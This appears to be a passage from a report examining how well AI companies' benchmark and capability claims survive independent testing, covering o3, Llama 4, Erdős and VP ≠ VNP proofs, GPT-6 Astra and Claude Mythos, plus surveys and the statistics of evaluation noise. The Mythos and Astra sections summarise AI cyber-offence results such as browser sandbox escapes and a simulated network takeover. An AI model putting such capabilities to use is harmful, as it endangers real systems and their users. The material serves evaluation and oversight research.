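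In April ARC Prize tested the released o3, which scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort the model returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, but solving the other seven would have raised its score only to 60%. At high effort it answered 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize kept that figure off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles. This was sensible, since a company could otherwise have quoted the 82% as if it were close to the December score.

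According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, that customers could not buy the preview's level of compute, and that it had tuned the released model for chat. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not directly trained the released model on it. ARC Prize publishes a training set for this purpose, so OpenAI broke no rule, but the training probably helped the preview's score.

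The preview was tested under almost all the conditions that critics of developer-reported scores ask for: an independent tester, unpublished questions and a stated compute limit. Its score was still a poor guide to the product, because outside testing before a launch shows only how the tested version performs. Another OpenAI model reached a score that high before long. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro, at less than $12 per puzzle.

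### Meta's Llama 4 on LMArena

On LMArena, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score that put the model second. But the model on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and not released. Meta mentioned this, though not prominently.

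Maverick was an open-weight model, which anyone could download, so the check took about a week. LMArena added the released version to its site, where it came 32nd. It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and many of that version's winning answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expected.

Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its scores. Forlini notes that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. His remark carries some weight because he had worked there, although he had left by then.

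In both the o3 and Llama 4 cases, the company advertised one system and released another, but the advertised systems did better for different reasons. o3's preview apparently did better at least partly because it had more compute, and customers who waited a year could buy that level of ability. Meta's experimental version did better because voters liked its style. A gap like o3's means that the ability exists but costs customers too much, while a gap like Meta's casts doubt on whether the score measured ability at all. Meta's score also wasn't beyond the rest of the industry, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro already ranked above it. This one episode can't show how much a company gains from trying many private variants on such a leaderboard, though experiments can.

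### Claims to have solved open mathematical problems

Some launch claims concern a discovery rather than a score. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that tracks which of them are still open.

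Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site only means that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found such papers. Weil deleted his post. Finding the papers was useful, since some were obscure enough that Bloom had missed them, but Weil's claim was false as stated. One person who knew the subject found the error in about a day, without needing access to the model.

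In January 2026, three months after Weil's post, GPT-5.2 produced a genuine proof for Erdős problem 728. A system from the company Harmonic translated it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously and that, as far as anyone could tell, the result was new.

The proofs of late 2026 concern far more famous questions. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The permanent is a number calculated from a grid of numbers in much the same way as the better-known determinant. VP ≠ VNP means that no formula-like procedure can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Both proofs came with Lean versions,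 according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

A Lean proof removes most of the difficulties that o3's score raised. A reader can check the proof without the model, the harness, the compute or the company's word, because Lean either accepts or rejects it, with the same result on any computer. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they care about.

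However, Lean would not have caught the mistake of October 2025, because the solutions GPT-5 found were presumably correct but not new. A proof checker can establish that a result is true, but not whether it is new or how much human help the model received. Novelty is easy to judge for VP ≠ VNP, because specialists had been looking for a proof for over forty years. For an obscure problem on a long list, judging novelty still takes an expert like Bloom.

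### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, ARC Prize published its own results for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI announced the model. The results included both the 99.9% that OpenAI advertised and the 62.7% that Astra scored with the benchmark's standard harness.

With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level, even with reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups and treats them as measuring different things. The standard harness compares models under identical minimal conditions, while the other setup tests a model with the tools its maker designed for it.

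OpenAI's claimed result therefore held up completely, but the press widely repeated a misleading comparison with the predecessor's 7.8%, which was not measured the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch story made this mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Buntz reported that no frontier model had reached 1% when the benchmark launched. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness Nvidia built. A near-perfect score is therefore not unique to Astra, and a good part of it is due to the software around the model.

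Forlini compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that other figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers containing made-up information, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Its predecessor's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back, so for a while Astra appeared to hallucinate almost five times less often than its predecessor, instead of about three times less often. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. That is a fair description, but noise of that size is about as large as the 4.2% rate itself.

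Rivals' scores changed too. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 dropped from 87.8% to 78%, which doubled Astra's apparent lead, and later settled at 83%. Not every revision helped OpenAI, since two Anthropic scores on a medical benchmark went up. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in the draft that reporters received to 99.9% in the published version, for an innocent reason that anyone can check. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% one or two settings lower, and OpenAI seems to have been late in applying its policy of reporting the best score at any effort level.

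The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis got less impressive results from its own tests, according to The Next Web. Astra scored 61 on the firm's index of general capability, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Fable 5.1. Its hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92%. This does not contradict OpenAI's 4.2%, because OpenAI used its own questions, and Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that doesn't know the right answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting it. Astra hallucinated much less than its predecessor in both tests, but neither test can confirm the other's percentage.

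### Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. It said the model had shown a leap in finding and exploiting software security flaws. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* summarizes Anthropic's claim that the model, with no human guidance, had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could repair their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing that included up to $100 million in free use.

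The restriction made the claim harder to check, and sceptics suspected marketing. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) summed up their case in its headline. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on many tests and had not caused a catastrophe. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that a security version of GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in outside tests.

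The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model soon after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued progress on short hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

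The broadest review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and plotted the models by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, the index alone gives only moderate evidence that Mythos was further ahead, but the difference was large on newer tests where scores were not yet close to the maximum.

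The review also explained part of the disagreement by showing that testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, an early checkpoint and the stronger version that Glasswing members received in April. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, so some sceptics were right about the model they had seen. With o3, the company had tested a stronger system than outsiders could get, but here some outside scores came from a weaker system than the one Anthropic was describing, which made a true claim look exaggerated. Several of the older benchmarks were also nearly saturated, meaning that good models already scored close to the maximum, so those tests could not show how much better a new model was.

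The index depends partly on the companies. It includes scores from their technical reports, and one of the tests behind Mythos Preview's large jump is Anthropic's own benchmark of flaws in financial contracts that run as software. AISI's simulations and two benchmarks with real software flaws also contributed, so the conclusion that Mythos was much better at exploiting known flaws doesn't depend on Anthropic's claims alone.

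The other half of Anthropic's claim, about finding flaws, is harder to assess. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The $100 million could also explain this increase, because organizations that suddenly search much harder will find more flaws with almost any capable model. There was no control group of organizations that spent as much on an older model. Fleischmann and Pons likewise lacked a control, because they ran no cells with ordinary water.

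The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, came closest to providing such a comparison. Several AI tools had already searched its code before Mythos Preview did. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is unusually well inspected, so this single case tests only how much Mythos adds to earlier checks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on a par with elite security researchers.

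Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploiting flaws was real and large, but that the gain in finding them for a given budget remained unclear. It thought the practical benefit might be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's head of security, similarly told Insurance Journal that Mythos searched code much faster and helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. By June Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5, which did modestly better.

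### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI made a comparable claim on 1 September 2026, two days before it launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's internal safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

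OpenAI had run public and private benchmarks and asked experts to test Astra. While attacking the newer flaws that OpenAI had collected for ExploitBench, Astra also found and used two previously unknown ones. In the experts' tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer itself, and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. The evidence is impressive, but all of it came from OpenAI.

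OpenAI's incentives are mixed. A "Critical" rating obliges it to build stronger safeguards and delay parts of a release, whereas a high mathematics score requires neither. By announcing the rating, OpenAI also tells customers and investors that it has the most powerful model in the world. An outsider can't infer from the rating alone which incentive mattered more.

Irregular, a security testing firm, worked with OpenAI on an early assessment. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra had solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges (38%), compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This confirms a large improvement, though Astra still failed most of the challenges, and the result does not establish whether it had passed the threshold.

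AISI came closer to testing the definition. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier simulations, this one had no weakness planted for the model to find. The model started on a computer with standard hacking tools but no login for the network. It was told to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) in the research department's domain, and was given no further guidance.

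AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models.

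*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also lists the limitations the institute published. OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the test does not show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders to respond to an intrusion. Its software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details because the feature did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models appear to be inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

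The router mistake is the most awkward of these, because getting past the outer machines was meant to be part of the challenge. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and never succeeded. Zorz also quotes AISI's finding that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. Stronger harnesses or bigger budgets might have improved the results.

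The test is good evidence for the second way of qualifying, which concerns new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal. It is weak evidence for the first, which requires success against many real systems, because the twenty-three successful runs were all on one network. Like cold fusion cells made from one batch of palladium, these runs show that the result is repeatable there, but a different network might behave differently. AISI plans to test other companies' models as well.

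### How the cases sort

Several of these announcements contained more than one claim, and the claims did not all fare equally well.

| Claim | What outsiders found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| o3 solves over 25% of FrontierMath | about 10% for the released model | different system tested |
| o3 preview scores 88% on ARC-AGI-1 | 88% for the preview, 53% for the released model | confirmed, but for a different system from the product |
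| Llama 4 Maverick ranks second on LMArena | 32nd for the released model | different system tested |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | solutions were already in print | false |
| VP ≠ VNP | the proofs have Lean versions | confirmed |
| Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9%, or 62.7% with the standard harness | confirmed |
| Astra's 99.9% against its predecessor's 7.8% | 62.7% against 7.8% in the same harness | smaller than claimed |
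| Mythos Preview is a leap in exploiting flaws | about seven months ahead of trend | confirmed |
| Mythos Preview is a leap in finding flaws | more flaws found, but far more spent on the search | unclear, perhaps smaller than claimed |
| Astra has "Critical" hacking ability | solved one hardened network without defenders | confirmed in part |

Only the Erdős claim was simply false, and it was a social media post about a discovery, not a benchmark score. In the other disputed cases, someone had measured the reported score, but on a system or under conditions that readers would not have assumed. Fleischmann and Pons, by contrast, presented the same cell they had used, but their measurements and the conclusions they drew from them were flawed.

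The table does not show how often developer-reported scores fail. Reporters write about disputes but rarely about scores that outside testers confirm. BusinessGhana listed four benchmark controversies from the first four months of 2025, including complaints about the charts for xAI's Grok 3, but a rate would also require the number of scores companies published in that time. There is also a bias in the other direction. OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test the o3 preview, and companies are presumably keener to issue such invitations when they expect a good result. Estimating a rate requires a survey that collects scores regardless of whether anyone complained.

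Later progress has also been much faster in these cases than in cold fusion. After more than 35 years, no widely accepted experiment has produced what the University of Utah announced. Models that customers could use reached o3's disputed FrontierMath score in eight months and its ARC-AGI-1 score in twelve, and AI solved an Erdős problem that was still open three months after the false claim. This progress does not make the original announcements accurate. Someone who bought access to o3 in April 2025 because of the 25% score got a model that scored 10%. But exaggeration does less damage to the company when better models soon follow. BusinessGhana called the o3 shortfall "a bit of a moot point" in the article that reported it, because OpenAI already had better models on sale.

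## Surveys of announcements, published scores and news coverage

No survey appears to have estimated what share of developer-reported scores fail an outside test. Researchers have studied four related questions: which benchmarks companies put in their announcements, how many scores have a second source, what technical reports leave out, and how reporters treat company claims.

### Which benchmarks companies announce

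Baack and colleagues read the announcements of 139 models that 11 large developers released in 2025, and recorded every benchmark the companies mentioned. They found at least one benchmark in 112 of the releases, and 231 different benchmarks in total. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

A reader therefore often can't compare two companies' models from their announcements. But the percentages understate the overlap, because they count each benchmark once, however often companies used it. A specialized test that one company mentioned once counts as much as AIME 2025, a mathematics contest that appeared in 46.8% of announcements. Use does fall quickly below the most popular few benchmarks. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% of announcements and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

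The sample also includes models that generate images, audio and video, which have little reason to share benchmarks with a programming model. Companies probably pick benchmarks that make their models look good, as Chan suggests, but these counts don't distinguish that from ordinary specialization. Telling the two apart would require the results that companies measured but didn't publish.

Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they presented their own models, and 19 of those dated from 2025. These numbers are smaller but more worrying, because in such cases a single company may have written the questions, run the test and published the score.

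The other finding concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a popular set of expert-written questions. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. A score on such questions partly measures agreement with a faulty answer key. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after this report.

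Baack and colleagues recorded what companies highlighted, but not who ran the tests or whether the scores were right. They also left out system cards, where companies report many other results, including most of their safety test results.

### How many scores have a second source

The *Evaluation Cards* database, which Reuel and colleagues built, comes closest to a survey of the scores themselves. In June 2026 it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, drawn from leaderboards, testing software and direct contributions. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark that these results cover.

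The 98.2% are not all unchecked company claims, because the only reporter is often an outsider, such as a university that runs a leaderboard. Developer-only reporting was most common for benchmarks of agents, at 15.1%, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%. Well-known models are also tested far more. Nineteen organizations had reported results for GPT-5, and 87% of its 213 results came from outsiders.

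The database is also incomplete. It listed FrontierMath as a benchmark on which only OpenAI had reported a score for GPT-5, although Epoch AI had published its own score in August 2025. The true share of pairs with a second source must therefore be higher than 1.8%, by an unknown amount.

Where several organizations did report a score, Reuel and colleagues checked whether they agreed. They flagged a disagreement when

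(highest score − lowest score) ÷ (top of the scale − bottom of the scale) > 0.05

On a benchmark scored from 0% to 100%, the threshold is a gap of more than 5 points. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, three organizations reported scores between 84.7% and 98.9%, a gap of 14.2 points. The database contained 181 groups in which more than one organization had scored the same model on the same metric, and the gap exceeded the threshold in 94 of them (51.9%).

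This does not show that companies inflate half of their scores, because the formula does not account for who reported the higher number or whether either party made the model. For example, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Neither of them made the model.

They may not even have tested the same model, since Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes. The database uses software to match different names for the same thing. When the researchers checked 200 names each of models, metrics and benchmarks, the software had handled 98.3% of the models correctly, but only 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. A wrong match can group results from two different tests, making their difference look like a disagreement.

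The threshold also doesn't account for chance. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so two extra correct answers raise a score by 6.7 points, enough for a flag. Near the top of a scale, the threshold can miss large differences in error rate. Scores of 95% and 99% count as agreement, although the lower score means five times as many wrong answers.

The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. About 900 model-benchmark pairs had more than one reporter, and only 7.2% of those had any flagged metric. On MMLU-Pro, two or more organizations had reported scores for 166 models, and 6 entries exceeded the threshold. Large disagreements are clearly common in some parts of the public record, but 51.9% is a poor estimate of the rate for AI scores in general.

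A better test of inflation would use the 180 pairs for which the database has results from both the developer and an outsider. If developers inflate their scores, theirs should be higher much more often than lower. A careful comparison would also match the settings, but the database records too few of them. For those 180 pairs, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Some settings may be missing because a company disclosed them in a footnote that nobody copied into the database. Counting which party reported the higher score would still be a useful start.

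### What technical reports leave out

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, published between 2020 and 2026. Eight included an evaluation by a third party. Eight gave results from rerunning the rival models under one setup, while 22 copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports. Four reported more than one training run or gave a spread across runs, and all four were published before 2024.

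Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, independently coded every report, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. The models had to support each answer with a quotation. A script confirmed that the quoted words were in the report, but no human checked the models' interpretations. On the items above, agreement between the first two models was good, at 0.73 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, though two models can misread a passage in the same way.

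The shortage of outside evaluations matters less for these models than it would for closed ones, because outsiders can test them soon after release, as they did with Llama 4. The single training runs are understandable, since a second full run costs as much as the first. A second run would also serve a different purpose from repeating the test, because it would show whether the same recipe produces an equally good model again. Copying rivals' scores is harder to excuse. A rival's model is sometimes unavailable, but rerunning a benchmark is usually cheap compared with training a model, and unless the benchmark is rerun, readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a more favorable harness.

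*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, including developers of closed models, on 100 items of disclosure. Two team members scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could contest the results. No company, not even IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 overall, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions on which it tested its model. Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell from what companies publish whether contamination raised any model's benchmark scores.

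The index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the items and added new companies in between, so the two averages are not directly comparable. But some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it used for training, but did not in 2025.

Announcements also do little to help readers judge whether a gain could be luck. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) states that model releases do not report confidence intervals (ranges that probably contain the true score). This is slightly overstated, because Anthropic published standard errors for Terminal-Bench-Science.

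The same study also tested whether higher scores translate into more finished work. For developers who switched to a newer model, it compared the code changes they proposed in the week before the model's release with those from the week after. By Anthropic's figures, the newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, but the developers did not merge (accept into the project) more of their changes. Developers almost always merged their own changes, so the measure reflects whether they thought the work was done and is a poor guide to its quality. The result is modest evidence against the ability claim, but it does not suggest that the scores are wrong.

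Academic researchers have many of the same habits. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the 29 expert reviewers agreed only moderately (0.524) on 46 papers that two of them read.

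These results concern the people who write benchmarks, not the companies that advertise with them. But they are a reason for caution about treating academic practice as the standard that company announcements fail to meet, because most of these papers contained no statistical test and peer reviewers at the best conferences still accepted them.

Companies and outsiders differ more in how they report harms. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them purely from third parties. They scored each source on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, giving 0 for no reported evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them. The developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party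 evaluations averaged 2.64.

Much of this gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party evaluations of a given subject, so almost all the evaluations they found reported something on it. They included developers' launch reports whether or not these mentioned the subject, and gave a zero to those that didn't. The scale also measures how detailed a report is, so an evaluation can score high and still be wrong.

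The decline over time is harder to dismiss, because it comes from comparing the same developers at different times. Reporting on environmental impact, for instance, fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One of the ten developer staff interviewed for the study said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If that is right, launch reports often omit a subject for commercial reasons. Outsiders also cannot fill some of the gaps, since only the developer knows how much energy it used or what it paid the people who labelled its data.

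### How the press treats company claims

Most research on AI news measures its subjects, sources and tone. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), published four years before ChatGPT, examined 760 articles from six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% concerned industry products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. In a 2024 passage that Baack and colleagues quote, Nielsen still held that AI coverage "tends to be led by industry sources" and often takes claims about the technology at face value.

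They also cite a milder assessment by Magalhães and Smit (2026), who closely read AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo. In their view, journalists do not necessarily fuel hype, since they treat a large impact from AI as inevitable but its course as open to dispute. A close reading of three newspapers can't establish how often reporters accept a company's figures.

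*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) goes further and describes a "cautionary bias" in North American news about AI. But a reporter can be wary of AI and still trust the company that makes it. For example, the news that Claude Mythos Preview had broken into every major operating system alarmed only people who believed Anthropic's claim.

The evidence on this point is better for health journalism, where researchers have traced individual claims from the scientific paper through the press release to the news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories that followed. Claims that went beyond the paper counted as exaggerated.

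| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories, if the release contained it | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than the paper gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Reporters thus seem to have added fairly little exaggeration but passed on much of the exaggeration in university press releases. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage. The study was observational, though, and a scientist who oversells a result to the press office may well oversell it to reporters too.

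Some of the same researchers then ran an experiment, reported in *Claims of causality in health news: a randomised trial* (Adams and colleagues, 2019). They randomly assigned 312 press releases to have their claims aligned with the evidence, to have an explicit caveat about cause and effect added, to have both changes, or to have neither. Press offices did not always accept the changes, and the differences between the assigned groups were small. Releases that did carry more accurate claims had more accurate news headlines, and the careful releases received no less news coverage.

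Universities exaggerate about AI research too. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the press release for the review by Bean and colleagues, stated that around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean". Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% gave a definition, and the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. A disputed definition is still a definition, so a reporter who relied on the release would have made the field sound worse than the reviewers found it.

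A health reporter can at least check a press release against the peer-reviewed paper, but at an AI launch any technical report comes from the same company as the announcement. A careful reporter may therefore copy the score exactly and still mislead readers by not saying who measured it.

No published study appears to have counted how often news reports of model scores name the tester. It would not be hard to collect the stories about a few dozen launches and record whether each one says who ran the test and with what harness. The Next Web's correction of its Astra story shows that reports sometimes omit these details and that some journalists notice, but not how common the omissions are.

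## Experiments on why the same model gets different scores

Two competent testers can run the same model on the same benchmark and publish different scores. Reuel and colleagues found gaps of more than 5 points in about half of the groups they could compare, but they could not determine the causes from their data. Experimenters can look for a cause by changing one part of a test and keeping the rest the same. They first have to rule out chance, because a gap that chance could easily produce needs no other explanation.

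### How large a gap chance can produce

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions its makers could have written. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* separate questions correctly, then

standard error of a score = √(p(1−p)/n)

When two models each answer their own set of questions, the errors combine:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

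If two models are equally good, their scores will differ by more than 1.96 of these standard errors only 5% of the time.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between o3's two FrontierMath scores. A score of 25% on 180 questions has a standard error of 3.2 points, and a score of 10% on 290 questions has one of 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference is 3.7 points, so the 15-point gap is about four standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than once in 20,000 tries. The conclusion holds even if OpenAI didn't use the smaller set, because with 290 questions in both tests the gap would be nearly five standard errors.

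Now suppose that two models score 49% and 47% on 500 questions each. The standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so the gap is only 0.6 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time. The number of questions each model must answer before a tester can reliably detect a real gap of this size is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.85 × 0.499 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 9,800

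The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. Benchmarks for agents are far smaller. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the three benchmarks in that index have 66, 124 and 132 tasks.

The formula can also make a score look more precise than it is. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading benchmark, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

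### Why it helps to give both models the same questions

If two students sit different exams, one may do better because that exam was easier. If they sit the same exam, this kind of luck mostly cancels out. The same is true of models, which tend to find the same questions hard. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, does not help anyone decide which is better, so only the questions on which they differ matter. In Miller's formula for this paired comparison, *r* is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions:

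standard error of the paired difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, pairing roughly halved the variance (the square of the standard error), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Halving the variance would cut the 9,800 questions needed in the last example to about 4,900.

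Much of the remaining error arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. Averaging many tries reduces that part. Wang worked out the smallest gap that would count as significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that score about 50%:

| Questions | Answers to each question | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| different for each model | one | 11 points |
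| different for each model | average of many | 8 points |
| same for both models | one | 8 points |
| same for both models | average of many | 2–4 points |

A tester can thus get several times the precision without writing new questions. But pairing requires both models' results on every question, and launch announcements usually give only total scores.

### Randomness between runs

A small random difference between two agent runs can grow, because the model's first command determines what it reads next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three open models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

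Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, did not make the scores stable. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how they group requests. This can change a word in the model's output, and one changed word can decide whether the model solves the task. In two such runs on the same task, a model began with the same text, then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score, which dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% for one model.

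Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with the typical spread they observed, a tester needs about 9 runs of each system to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 runs to detect a 1-point improvement. This is much more encouraging than needing 9,800 questions, but repeated runs can only show which system is better on those 500 tasks.

### Picking the best of many variants

One of the systems that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times averaged 23.9%, but its best run scored 26.4%. A company that announced only the best run would have reported a score 2.5 points above the average without improving the system.

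The expected gain from picking the best score grows slowly with the number of tries. If all the variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of 2 scores 0.6 standard errors too high on average, the best of 10 scores 1.5 too high, and the best of 27 scores 2.0 too high. For a model that scores 50% on 500 questions, two standard errors are 4.5 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before releasing Llama 4.

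That figure assumes each variant gets its own questions. If all 27 answer the same ones, an easy or hard set raises or lowers all their scores together, and only the randomness between runs helps the winner. With a run-to-run spread of 1.5 points, the expected gain is about 3 points. Meta's variants were also presumably not equally good, so the top score probably reflected a better model as well as luck. The company can separate the two by testing the winner again and publishing only the second score.

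### Prompts and harnesses

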